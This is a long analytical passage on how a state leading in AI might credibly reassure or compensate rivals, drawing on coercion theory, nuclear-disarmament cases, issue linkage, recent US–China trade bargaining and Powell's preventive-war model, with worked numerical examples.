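A threat only works if it comes with a promise not to carry it out if the target complies. Someone told "stop or I'll shoot" has no reason to stop if they expect to be shot anyway. Thomas Schelling made this point in 1966, but Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that scholars have since concentrated on threats and neglected the promises that go with them. In their theory, a powerful state is more likely to win a fight, which makes its threats easier to believe but also makes it harder to believe its assurances that it won't come back with further demands.

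Suppose a rival thinks a moderately strong leader is 60% likely to attack it if it keeps racing and 10% likely if it stops. Stopping reduces the risk of attack by 50 percentage points. A much stronger leader might be 95% likely to attack if the rival keeps racing and 70% likely if it stops. Stopping then reduces the risk by only 25 points, so the rival has less reason to stop even though it is in more danger.

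Cebul and colleagues tested their theory in March 2018 on a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans. Participants read about an imaginary crisis in 2025, in which China demanded that the United States recognise Chinese sovereignty over islands administered by Japan. China threatened to harass American forces if the United States refused, and promised peaceful relations if it agreed. The researchers randomly varied which side was stronger in the region and whether China had kept an earlier deal with Vietnam over other islands or had gone back to demand more.

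In the experiment, participants believed China's threats more and its assurances less when China was stronger. They believed its assurances more when it had kept its deal with Vietnam, and they were more willing to accept its demands when they believed both the threats and the assurances. The participants were members of the public, not officials, though results were similar among those who most resembled policymakers. The experiment also concerned regional military superiority, which is much more limited than supremacy over every other state.

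Cebul and colleagues argue that a record of restraint makes a state's promises more credible because it suggests that the state's aims are limited, and because it gives the state a reputation that it would lose by breaking its word. Only the fear of losing that reputation could make a state with aggressive aims keep a promise, and only while it still needed the reputation. They cite Bismarck, who took no territory from Austria after defeating it in 1866 and later used treaties to persuade other powers that Germany wanted nothing more. His successors undid this work. An AI leader that wanted such a record would have to start building it well before it had supremacy, for example by not adding demands after a rival had made a concession.

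American governments have often neglected assurances, or promises of restraint, when bargaining. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly 2025) reports that American threats have succeeded between 18% and 31% of the time, depending on how scholars count. Pauly also counted threats and assurances in US national security strategies published since 1987 and found, on average, thirteen times as many threats as assurances. He describes an "assurance dilemma", in which the steps a state takes to make its threats believable make its assurances less believable.

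He gives three reasons why a state might expect punishment even if it complies, and all of them apply to AI:

- The other side has several demands. China might stop racing and still face American export controls because of a dispute over trade or human rights. The United States could reduce this fear by tying particular controls to AI alone.
- Other actors can inflict punishment of their own. The American president might make a deal that Congress or an ally then wrecked. Pauly recommends showing the rival that those who made the promise can control these spoilers.
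- Complying reveals information. A rival that let inspectors into its data centres would also be showing the leader where to aim. If the leader first told the rival what it already knew, the rival would have less to fear from admitting it.

### Two guarantees to states that disarmed

Ukraine inherited about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads when the Soviet Union broke up. It agreed to send them to Russia in return for fuel for its power stations, financial help and the Budapest Memorandum, which it signed with Russia, the United States and Britain on 5 December 1994. The other three states promised:

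- to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders
- not to use force against it, except in self-defence or as the UN Charter allows
- not to use economic pressure to bend it to their interests
- not to use nuclear weapons against it, unless it attacked them alongside a nuclear state
- to seek help for it from the UN Security Council if it faced aggression involving nuclear weapons
- to consult if a question arose about any of these commitments

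The United States, Britain and Russia did not promise to defend Ukraine in the 1994 Budapest Memorandum. American negotiators insisted on the word "assurances" in the English text because "guarantees" could have implied a duty to fight.

The last warheads left Ukraine in 1996. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. When Ukraine called for consultations in March 2014, Russia didn't attend, and Vladimir Putin suggested that the revolution in Kyiv had created a new state with which Russia had signed no agreements. Russia could also veto any action by the Security Council. The United States and Britain eventually sent large quantities of weapons, but they didn't join the war.

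Ukraine received the fuel, and nobody could take it back once the reactors had burned it. Russia broke its promise of restraint as soon as it was willing to accept the consequences, even though it was nowhere near a decisive strategic advantage. This is discouraging for any state that would have to rely on promises from an AI leader it could not hurt. Budapest is weaker evidence that Ukraine should have kept the warheads, because Moscow controlled the launch codes. Ukraine would have needed time and money to take control of the weapons, while both Russia and the United States pressed it to give them up.

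Libya had a nuclear weapons programme but no bomb. According to Pauly, Muammar Gaddafi took American threats more seriously after the attacks of 11 September 2001, yet he expanded the programme. In late 2001 or early 2002 Libya paid the Pakistani smuggler A. Q. Khan at least $100 million for a plant with 10,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Secret talks with the United States and Britain about Libya's weapons programme began in March 2003. The Libyans asked for non-aggression pacts but were told that Libya had to disarm before it could receive any guarantees. Gaddafi suspected a trap, especially after the invasion of Iraq.

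Pauly thinks the talks succeeded because the Americans and British gradually learned to reassure Gaddafi. They kept the Israelis and American hard-liners out of the talks. In October 2003 they intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, but told the Libyans privately instead of announcing it. Gaddafi's son later said this convinced his father that he was dealing with sincere people. In December Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006.

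In February 2011 Libyans rose against Gaddafi. The Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, and the United States, Britain, France and other countries bombed his forces for seven months. Rebels killed him in October. Cebul and colleagues write that the United States had "arguably" broken its assurances not to seek regime change.

The offer in 2003 may still have been sincere, since the United States had a different president by 2011, and he was responding to a revolt that nobody had foreseen. Gaddafi might also have fallen if he had kept his programme, because he might still have had no bomb. But the case shows how little an assurance may be worth in a crisis that the negotiators never discussed. Keeping opponents out of the talks made the offer easier to believe, but it didn't bind those opponents or later governments. In March 2011, North Korea's government described Libya's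 disarmament as a way of preparing the country for attack. A rival deciding whether to trust an AI leader would know what happened to Libya and how North Korea interpreted it.

### Territory, troops and seats

Territory has an advantage over a promise because the rival holds it from the first day. The leader would have to use force openly to take it back, which is harder to excuse than ending a payment. A leader with AI supremacy might still be able to retake it. Territory can also strengthen the recipient and put it in a better position to demand more, a problem Fearon modelled in 1996.

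A leading state is unlikely to offer its own land. It could more easily withdraw troops or weapons from near the rival's borders, as the United States did to settle the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy secretly agreed to remove 15 nuclear missiles from Turkey, and they were gone by April 1963. The Soviet Union could verify their removal. But the United States already planned to replace them with missiles on submarines, so it gave up little. An AI leader might also readily withdraw forces that its new weapons had made obsolete. The rival should value such an offer by the danger it removes, not by the forces' past importance.

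A sphere of influence is a broader concession, in which one great power agrees not to interfere with another's dominance over a region. In October 1944 Churchill and Stalin divided influence in south-eastern Europe by percentages, with 90% for Britain in Greece and 90% for the Soviet Union in Romania. Stalin did little to help the Greek communists when British troops fought them that December. Such a deal could appeal to a rival that mainly wants security and respect in its own region. It would be less attractive if the leader's AI companies and influence operations could still reach everyone there.

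The leader could also give the rival a seat on the bodies that govern its AI. The seat might entitle the rival only to information and advice, or it might let the rival add its own tests before the leader deployed a system. A veto over military uses would be worth far more to the rival, but it would also be the hardest to obtain, because the leader would then need its rival's permission to use its greatest advantage.

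In 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, it proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have created an international authority to control dangerous nuclear work everywhere. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were in place, and no state could use its veto to escape punishment for violations. The Soviet Union would have had a seat but expected its opponents to outvote it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who say the Soviet government rejected the plan as an unfair attempt to preserve American dominance. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. A share in decisions is therefore not enough if the rival expects to lose every important vote and has to accept controls before the leader disarms.

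### Paying with other people's interests

Some of these concessions would do the leader little harm because somebody else would bear the loss. Kennedy didn't ask Turkey before trading away the missiles on its soil. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France let Germany take the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia without including the Czechoslovak government in the talks. Germany occupied most of what remained within six months.

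The calculations in earlier sections leave out such losses. In one of them, the leader gave way in another dispute, losing 0.1 while the rival gained 0.4. If a third country lost 0.6 as a result, the deal would still satisfy every condition in the model and look excellent to both negotiators, but the three countries together would be worse off by 0.3.

Taiwan is the hardest case. China claims the island and might want it, or an end to American military support for it, in return for accepting an American lead in AI. The United States has promised to sell Taiwan weapons but hasn't promised to fight for it, so an American government could abandon it without breaking a treaty. The trade would still be unacceptable to most of Taiwan's 23 million people, who have an elected government and don't want to be ruled from Beijing.

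The trade might also undermine the lead it was supposed to secure, because Taiwanese factories make most of the world's most advanced chips. If China gained control of them intact, it could train better systems and cut off the United States. If fighting destroyed the factories, both countries would lose. The United States would have to build enough factories elsewhere first, which would take years and reveal its plans.

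Taiwan could resist too. It ran a secret nuclear weapons programme until the United States forced it to stop in 1988. Japan and South Korea, which rely on American protection, might build their own nuclear weapons if the United States abandoned Taiwan. Some states that lost from the deal could then become new rivals for the leader to pay.

A smaller concession might not satisfy China. In 1982 the United States said it intended to gradually reduce its arms sales to Taiwan, but ten years later it agreed to sell the island 150 fighter aircraft. The Chinese government considered the sale a broken promise, whereas American officials argued that the reduction had always depended on China's behaviour. China would probably want a new concession on Taiwan to be much harder to reverse, which would make it worse for the Taiwanese.

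### Sharing benefits or sharing power

The leader could also offer the rival AI itself, as either a benefit or a source of power. Benefit sharing means giving others income or services from AI without greatly changing the balance of power. Power sharing means giving them capabilities or control that the giver can't easily take back. If the leader lets a rival's hospitals use its best system over the internet, it shares a benefit, because it can watch what they do and switch the service off. Handing over a copy of the system would share power, because the rival could then use it without the leader's permission.

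Many offers fall between these extremes. The leader could give the rival a system several generations old, or one that only designs medicines. It could supply chips that run finished systems but can't train new ones, if engineers manage to build such chips. It could share defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, which would make the rival safer without adding much to its ability to attack. Money would also give the rival power if there were enough of it and the leader couldn't stop the payments.

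Because the leader could cut off benefits at any time, a rival that gives up its own AI programme may insist on some power as well. The leader will worry about helping the rival catch up, and about terrorists stealing what it shares.

### A pact that pays in knowledge

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a deal that pays the rival in technology. Two states can do AI research over many periods, and one of them starts ahead. In each period:

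- Each state decides whether to do research, which costs it 1.
- Research may produce a discovery. It may also cause an accident that harms both states.
- The state that is ahead may share discoveries that the other lacks. A state that is alone in having a discovery gets its full value, and once both have it they split the value equally.
- Any discovery by the state in front may turn out to be transformative AI, which ends the race. The winner then gains in every later period and the loser suffers in every later period.

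Under the pact, the rival does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the rival an older one, so the gap between them never changes. If the leader fails to share or the rival starts doing research, the pact ends and both go back to competing.

The leader can then be sure of reaching transformative AI first. The rival gets a steady supply of technology without paying for research or repeating the leader's mistakes. Both suffer fewer accidents, because only one of them is trying out new systems. No outside enforcer is needed if each state prefers the pact to a race.

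Whether they do depends on the size of the gap. In one worked example, each discovery is worth 0.9 per period, research succeeds 40% of the time, and each new discovery has a 10% chance of being transformative AI. The winner gains 1 per period and the loser loses 4.

| Leader is ahead by | Leader prefers | Rival prefers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | Pact | Race | Race |
| 2 discoveries | Pact | Pact | Pact holds |
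| 3 or more | Race | Pact | Race |

A rival just one discovery behind has too good a chance of overtaking to give up. A leader three ahead is so likely to win that it would rather keep its discoveries to itself. The pact can therefore work only at a gap in between, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. The effect depends on how much ordinary discoveries are worth. If they are worth little, a rival far enough behind will not race, and may drop out without any payment. If they are worth too much, the pact fails at every gap.

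Higher stakes can make the pact easier to sustain. When Stafford and Trager reduce the loser's loss from 4 to 1, the rival accepts the pact at any gap, but the leader always refuses because it has less to fear from a race. If the leader still stood to lose 4 but could persuade the rival to expect a loss of only 1, then on the same figures the pact would hold at a gap of one discovery as well as two. A believable security guarantee could have this effect because it would reduce only the rival's fear of defeat.

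Stafford and Trager also let the leader pay in cash. The gap between the two states then keeps growing, and the leader is willing to pay less as a race becomes less of a threat. If the rival would eventually give up racing anyway, the leader can stop paying once it is far enough ahead. The rival would do better to start racing shortly before that happens. The leader expects this and would stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies at each earlier point, back to the beginning, so neither state will sign. This happens when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still a long way off. Sharing technology avoids the problem by keeping the rival close enough to resume the race, but in some other cases cash works and technology doesn't.

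The pact can survive some secrecy. A rival that researched in secret would still have to pay for the work, and an accident could expose it, so under some conditions the rival prefers to rely on what the leader shares. If the rival can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can share them on a fixed schedule. This arrangement may collapse even if the leader isn't cheating, because a leader that makes no discoveries for a while may run out of things to share and appear to be withholding them.

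Stafford and Trager compare their pact to the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states gave up the right to build nuclear weapons and the nuclear powers promised to share civilian nuclear technology. The first American and Soviet proposals only banned the spread of weapons, and the articles on sharing were added after states without the bomb demanded something in return. The historian Dane Swango denies that the treaty was such a trade, and some studies find that states that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons.

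The treaty is also a poor guide to relations between great powers. The weaker states that joined it accepted the lead of five stronger ones, including the Soviet Union, which kept its arsenal. Some of the weaker states also had allies with nuclear weapons to protect them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reports that Boudreaux and colleagues think the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. In a deal over AI supremacy, China's position would be closer to the Soviet Union's in 1946 than to a small state's in 1968.

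The model ends when the leader reaches transformative AI. Until then the rival can punish cheating by racing, but afterwards neither state has any moves left. If transformative AI gave the leader a decisive strategic advantage, the leader could take back everything it had shared. The rival would be safe only if the deal had given it something that still worked against the leader, such as a nuclear deterrent the leader couldn't disable or defences it couldn't break. A concession of power therefore lasts longer than money because it limits the leader's supremacy. The leader could still be far richer and more advanced than anyone else, but it would have to give up the ability to dictate to the rival.

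## Linking AI to other disputes

A leader that doesn't want to hand over cash or power could instead give way in a dispute unrelated to AI. This requires the smallest sacrifice when the two states rank their disputes differently, because each can then give up what it values less.

### Trading what each side values less

Suppose the leader values the AI lead at 10 and getting its way on a second issue at 3. The rival values the AI lead at 6 and the second issue at 7. If they tossed a coin for each issue, each side would expect 6.5. If the leader instead takes the AI lead and the rival gets its way on the second issue, the leader gets 10 and the rival gets 7, so both do better without either paying the other.

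If the rival values the AI lead at 9 instead, the coin tosses would give it 8, so it will refuse a trade worth 7 unless the leader adds at least 1. The leader can add up to 3.5, the difference between the 10 it gets from the trade and the 6.5 it would get from the coin tosses. Both states now care more about AI than about the second issue, but they can still make a deal because the leader's preference is much stronger.

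| Rival's value for the AI lead | Rival expects from the coin tosses | Cash it needs on top of the trade | Most the leader would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6.5 | None | 3.5 |
| 9 | 8 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 14 | 10.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 16 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |

If the rival values the AI lead at more than 14, the leader can't afford to buy the rival out, and it would make more sense for the rival to buy out the leader.

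A concession is worth less if the rival would probably have won the second issue anyway. Suppose the rival in the first example already had a 90% chance of winning that issue. It would expect 9.3 without a deal, and would want 2.3 in cash on top of the trade. So the leader can get much in return only for conceding something it could otherwise have kept. The example also treats the two issues as independent, which would be wrong if the second issue were access to AI chips.

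### Offers and threats

Tollison and Willett (1979) applied the economics of exchange to diplomacy in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*. They observed that in most of the well-known attempts at linkage, a country that was dominant in one area was trying to use its power there to get its way in others, rather than to make a mutually advantageous exchange.

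An offer and a threat can produce the same settlement. Suppose the rival already holds the second issue securely and has an even chance of winning the AI lead. Using the first set of values, it expects 10. The leader then threatens to contest the second issue too, at even odds, unless the rival accepts its lead in AI. Refusing would now be worth 6.5 to the rival and giving in 7, so it gives in. The leader ends up with the AI lead and the rival with the second issue, as in the original trade. But the trade left the rival 0.5 better off, whereas the threat leaves it 3 worse off, so it has good reason to resent the settlement and look for a way out.

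Sebenius (1983) showed in *Negotiation arithmetic* that adding an issue can create room for agreement or give one side an advantage, but it can also destroy an agreement that was otherwise possible. Removing an issue can have the same effects, so negotiators sometimes do better to leave a subject out. James Morrow argued in 1992 that offering to link issues in a crisis can look like weakness and so encourage the other side to hold out for more.

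The second issue may also be too small to make up for a shift in power. Kennard and colleagues treat a side payment as a second issue that states can easily turn into money, and they limit how much a state can pay. In their model, payments can make up for a moderate shift in power between two states. After a larger shift, the states have to distort the agreement itself to keep the peace, and if the shift is large enough, war always follows.

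### Trade offers and European alliances

For a long time, the evidence that linkage works came mostly from a few case studies and from signed treaties. Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, also looked at negotiations that failed. He combined a database of military alliances with failed talks found in diplomatic histories of Europe, then matched negotiations in which a state offered trade cooperation with similar ones in which no state did.

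Poast's doctoral dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, estimates that trade offers raised the probability of agreement by 36 percentage points between 1860 and 1945. Historians may have overlooked some offers that failed to produce an agreement, which would make linkage look more effective than it was. Allowing for this, Poast calculated that the effect was at most 23 points.

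When he applied the method to 1815–1859, he found that trade offers instead reduced the chance of agreement by 51 percentage points. Free-trade agreements became an accepted tool of European diplomacy only after Britain and France signed one in 1860, so earlier offers may have had little value or even caused suspicion. Richard Cobden, who campaigned for free trade in Britain, said that urging it on foreigners only helped its opponents abroad, because people there distrusted England's motives.

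Both estimates rest on very few cases. Poast found 308 alliance negotiations between 1815 and 1945, of which 181 succeeded. Only 12 negotiations included a trade offer, and another eight included an offer of aid. In one of the failed negotiations, the British prime minister, Benjamin Disraeli, asked Austria-Hungary "How much money do you want?" when he tried to recruit it against Russia in 1877.

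Poast argues that linkage should work in most negotiations if it works when a state's survival is at stake. I doubt this extends to AI supremacy. States negotiating an alliance usually have a common enemy and want their partner to be strong, while an AI leader and its rival fear each other's strength. The study is therefore better evidence that a trade concession can complete a deal both sides already want than that it can persuade a state to accept a dangerous rival's superiority.

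### How Congress changed the price of détente

The American attempt at linkage in the 1970s involved two nuclear-armed rivals, so it is closer to the AI case. When Richard Nixon became president in 1969, he and his adviser Henry Kissinger wanted progress on arms control and trade to depend on Soviet help elsewhere, above all in ending the Vietnam War. Soviet leaders refused to connect the issues, and arms talks began that November anyway.

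Soviet leaders put arms control ahead of Vietnam in 1972. That May, Nixon mined North Vietnam's harbours two weeks before he was due in Moscow. The Soviet government protested but went ahead with the summit, where the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and an interim agreement on offensive missiles.

They followed this with a trade agreement in October. The Soviet Union would repay $722 million of its Second World War debts. In return, the United States would offer government credit and charge Soviet goods the same tariffs as goods from most other countries. Congress had to approve the lower tariffs.

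In August, however, the Soviet government had imposed a heavy tax on educated people who wanted to emigrate, many of whom were Jewish. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik responded with an amendment that would deny normal tariffs and government credit to communist countries that restricted emigration.

Soviet leaders had bargained over debts and foreign policy, but Congress was now asking them to change how they treated their own citizens. They quietly stopped collecting the tax and let about 35,000 Jews leave in 1973. In October 1974 Jackson announced that he and Kissinger had reached an understanding about emigration, and that he expected at least 60,000 people a year to be allowed out. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, denied in a letter to Kissinger that his government had promised any such thing.

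In December 1974, Congress passed the Jackson–Vanik amendment and also limited new government credit for the Soviet Union to $300 million over four years. The Soviet Union was now being asked to give up more and would receive less. It rejected the trade agreement in January 1975, and only about 13,000 Jews left the country that year.

Supporters of the amendment can point out that the number rose to about 51,000 in 1979, when Soviet leaders again wanted an arms treaty and better trade terms. So Moscow may have been able to make concessions quietly even with the amendment in force. But Jackson had made a private understanding public, which turned it into a test of whether Moscow would obey Congress.

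Linkage can also help a government overcome opposition at home. *International Institutions and Issue Linkage* (Christina Davis, 2004) argues that it did so in trade talks between the United States, Japan and the European Union. Farmers resisted opening their markets, but adding other issues gave more people a stake in the outcome. Davis also argues that international institutions made the link more credible. Nixon and Kissinger had no comparable institution behind their bargain, and they agreed on terms before they knew what Congress would accept. A state leading in AI could avoid that mistake by consulting its legislature before making an offer.

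### What the United States and China traded

In 2025 and 2026 the United States and China bargained over chips, minerals and tariffs, often by imposing a penalty and then offering to suspend it. China had already banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024. These materials are used in semiconductors and military equipment. According to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), many people saw the ban as retaliation for President Biden's wider restrictions on chip technology. In April 2025, as President Trump raised tariffs, China also imposed controls on seven rare earths, metals that include the ingredients of powerful magnets.

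That same month the United States stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, an AI chip the company had designed to comply with earlier American rules. It reversed this decision in July, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the reversal was part of a deal for Chinese magnets.

China greatly expanded its rare-earth controls in October, and Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. At the end of the month he and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed on a truce. China suspended the new controls for a year and promised to buy American soybeans. The United States halved a 20% tariff and suspended a rule that would have extended its export controls to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Trump said afterwards they had not discussed Taiwan. In December he said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a more powerful chip, in return for 25% of the revenue.

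Trump and Xi met three more times in the first eleven months of 2026. By the end of their September summit in Washington, they had agreed on a framework for cutting tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction and on extending the truce to 10 January 2027. Both governments put the extension into effect on 9 November, as Fitzgerald reported in *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026).

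The September summit also produced a dialogue on what the White House calls "super intelligence". In a speech covered by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to use it to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. He said they had also agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents, but that their interests would not always coincide.

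Officials had already discussed AI during economic and trade consultations that month, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). But discussing two subjects in the same talks does not by itself link them, and neither government announced that the AI dialogue depended on tariffs or minerals. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists Taiwan and technology competition among the questions the summit left unresolved.

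At their next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump told Xi that the United States did not support independence for Taiwan, according to the Chinese government. Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* notes that this is the usual American wording, and that China has sought a stronger statement, that the United States "opposes" independence. The Chinese account mentioned no change in American policy and no binding agreement on AI.

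Some analysts think China got more than the announcements show. In HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* (2026), Dan Wang of the Eurasia Group counts the American position on Taiwan and looser technology controls as Chinese gains, and says the United States gained nothing strategically. The same article reports that China was on track to meet its soybean pledge for 2026 but had made only a fraction of the other farm purchases it promised. Rare-earth shipments were still far below their earlier level. China may have driven a hard bargain, or may just have been slow to deliver. None of this shows that the United States traded a position on Taiwan for anything in particular.

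None of these exchanges led China to accept American AI supremacy, and China made no public promise to slow its AI programme or stay behind. If Lutnick's account is right, it was the United States that made a concession on AI in the H20 deal, giving up a small part of its advantage to get magnets.

### Can the threat of retaliation hold a deal together?

Linked deals are supposed to enforce themselves, because if the leader breaks its promise on one issue, the rival can stop cooperating on the other. Susanne Lohmann set out the theory in *Linkage Politics* (1997), using a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate and can punish cheating in this way.

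Suppose the leader has promised the rival a share of its income from AI, and the rival has promised a steady supply of minerals. The leader values a benefit of 1 a year, starting next year, at 5 today. It would gain 8 at once by breaking the AI promise, but would lose cooperation on AI safety worth 1 a year. It would gain 2 at once by cheating on its side of the minerals deal, but would lose supplies worth 3 a year.

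| Arrangement | Gain from cheating | Value of what the leader then loses | Does the leader keep its word? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI promise alone | 8 | 5 | No |
| Minerals deal alone | 2 | 15 | Yes |
| Both, linked | 10 | 20 | Yes |

The minerals deal is valuable enough to protect the AI promise as well as itself.

Poast (2013), in *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?*, tested whether linkage makes allies more reliable. He studied buffer states, which lie between two countries that are at war or have recently fought. Other states are reluctant to stand by them because they are so likely to be invaded. In his dissertation, Poast reports that buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions suffered fewer invasions and occupations than other buffer states, and that their allies exploited them less often. These results are encouraging, but states may have offered trade mainly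 to the buffer states they already meant to protect.

The US–China truce shows that retaliation can work between rivals, but also that it may not follow an alleged breach. According to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), Chinese export controls helped push the United States to back down in the 2025 trade war. Days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced AI chips through data centres abroad. China's Commerce Ministry said this violated understandings between the two leaders and threatened countermeasures. Yet on 24 November it extended the suspension of its minerals ban by another two months, to 27 January 2027.

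China may have been holding back its strongest response. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that Beijing wanted to stop a spiral of further export controls, and that cutting off rare earths again would destroy the truce. Retaliation would have hurt China too. But China's restraint evidently did not lead the United States to hold back, because the day after the extension it announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods over excess manufacturing capacity.

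The two governments had not published a rule about overseas data centres, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the United States had broken a promise. A deal over AI would need clearer terms. The rival would have to know what counted as a breach, be able to detect one, and be willing to punish it even if doing so also hurt the rival. If the leader expected the rival to hold back as China did, the link would not deter the leader from breaking the deal.

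### If AI makes the rival's exports unnecessary

China's leverage from minerals depends on how hard its supplies are to replace. China produced 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium in 2025, about 80% of its natural graphite and 36% of its mined antimony, according to US Geological Survey estimates quoted by The Straits Times. But a high share may not last. Producers get gallium mainly as a by-product of refining aluminium, so other countries could make more if they built the equipment. After China restricted rare-earth shipments to Japan in 2010, Japan cut its dependence on Chinese supplies from about 90% to about 60% over the next decade.

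Advanced AI could speed up this process by finding substitutes or cheaper ways to extract and recycle scarce materials. Materials Nexus, a British company, said in 2024 that it had used AI to design a rare-earth-free magnet in three months. But manufacturers still have to produce a new material cheaply and in bulk, and a new mine or refinery usually takes years to build. If AI could design a magnet but not speed up construction, China would keep much of its leverage.

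The rival's leverage may even grow at first. A country that is rapidly building data centres, robots and weapons needs more chips and magnets, and a shortage would delay it most when it was trying hardest to stay ahead. But the leader would also have a strong reason to stockpile minerals and look for other suppliers.

In the example above, suppose AI eventually reduces the value of the rival's minerals to the leader from 3 a year to 0.5. The leader would still gain 10 at once by breaking both promises, but it would now lose only 7.5, so the linked deal would fail. If the two deals had been separate, the leader would have kept the minerals agreement, because it would gain 2 by cheating and lose 2.5. The link that once protected the AI promise would now make the minerals agreement fail too.

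Other economic threats could weaken in the same way. If the leader's economy grew many times larger while the rival's did not, losing access to the rival's market would hardly matter to the leader. A threat to attack the leader or its allies might last longer because it doesn't depend on what the leader needs to buy. But threatening war over a missed payment is much less believable than threatening to withhold gallium, and the rival would suffer terribly if it followed through. A rival that expects its economic leverage to fade should therefore ask for concessions it can collect while the leader still needs its exports.

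## Why the promise may not survive the shift in power

Once the leader has AI supremacy, the rival may no longer be able to punish it for breaking the deal. A rival that foresees this has a reason to fight while it still can, even if the leader's offer is generous and sincere.

### Powell's condition for war

Powell explains preventive war with a model in which two states divide a flow of benefits that arrives every year. They can agree on this year's division, but neither can bind itself to a division in later years. Either can also fight, which wastes some of the benefits but gives it a chance of taking the rest for good. If one state is about to become much stronger, it has to offer the other enough now to keep it from fighting. It can offer everything available this year and a promise about the future, but the other will believe only a promise that the stronger state would still want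 to keep later.

Let B be the value today of the whole flow of benefits, and δ the discount factor, which is what a benefit next year is worth as a fraction of the same benefit now. M₁(t) is what the rising state could expect from fighting in year t, and M₂(t) is what the declining state could expect. Since the rising state could get M₁(t+1) by fighting next year, it would never settle for less then. The most it can credibly offer today is therefore this year's benefits, worth 1, plus δ[B − M₁(t+1)]. If that is less than M₂(t), the declining state fights. Powell rearranges this condition as:

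δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

The left side is how much stronger the rising state becomes in a year, and the right side is what the two states save by not fighting. War follows if the left side is larger.

In a deal over AI, the leader is the rising state and the rival is the declining one. Suppose the benefits are worth 1 a year and the discount factor is 0.9, so the whole flow is worth 10. If the rival fights now, it has a 0.4 chance of winning everything and loses 1 in the conflict whatever the outcome, so fighting is worth 3 to it (0.4 × 10 − 1). A year later, the leader's AI has cut that chance to 0.05. Fighting would then be worth −0.5 to the rival (0.05 × 10 − 1), so it would not fight, and the leader would not need to pay it anything.

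The leader can offer the rival all of this year's benefits, but they are worth only 1 and the rival expects nothing afterwards, so it fights. Both states lose by fighting. If conflict also reduces the leader's payoff by 1, the leader expects 5, and the two states together get 8 instead of 10.

Hard bargaining after the shift would not save the deal. The leader could then expect 8.5 from fighting (0.95 × 10 − 1), so the rival could get at most 1.5, worth 1.35 today. Adding this year's benefits brings the total to 2.35, still less than 3. In Powell's condition, the left side is 2.65 and the right side is 2.

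The result depends heavily on how much the rival would lose from conflict. If that loss were 3 rather than 1, fighting would be worth only 1, and the rival would accept this year's benefits without any promise. A loss equal to one year's benefits seems far too low for a war between nuclear powers, though it might be realistic for a campaign of covert sabotage. The United States faced a large shift in power in the 1950s, as the Soviet Union built up its nuclear forces. President Eisenhower never started a war with the Soviet Union, but Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which he wondered whether the endless cost of deterrence might oblige the United States to start one at the best moment.

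Surprise makes bargaining harder. A state that negotiates instead of attacking gives the other side a chance to strike first, which is itself a shift in power. Suppose striking first raises a state's chance of winning by 15 percentage points and being struck first lowers it by 15. In Powell's model, if fighting destroys a fifth of the benefits, patient states will fight in this case, because any advantage above 12.5 points is enough. Cyberattacks often depend on surprise, so a rival that planned to disable the leader's data centres might not want to reveal its anger by negotiating first.

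### How large a binding share would have to be

If the leader could bind itself, the rival in this example would need a promise of about 22% of the benefits from next year onwards. Those benefits are worth 9 today. Fighting is worth 3 to the rival, and the rival would receive 1 this year, so the promise would have to be worth 2.

AI could make the required share much smaller. Suppose it makes every later year's benefits ten times larger, and that conflict would destroy the data centres and end the growth. Fighting is still worth 3 to the rival, but the future benefits of peace are now worth 90, so a binding share of about 2.2% would be enough.

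The rival would want far more if it could seize the AI and enjoy the growth itself. Winning would then be worth 91, and fighting would be worth 35.4 (0.4 × 91 − 1). The leader would have to promise about 38%, up from the original 22%, because the prize has grown and the cost of fighting has not. The table shows what happens when a victorious rival is not certain to capture the AI in working order.

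| Chance that a victorious rival captures the AI | Value of fighting | Binding share the rival needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 2.2% |
| 10% | 6.2 | 5.8% |
| 50% | 19.2 | 20% |
| 100% | 35.4 | 38% |

A rival that can only bomb data centres belongs near the top of the table. A rival that could steal a working copy of the leader's system and has the chips to run it belongs further down. A rival that might win the race with its own AI also belongs further down, because it would then have the growth without capturing anything.

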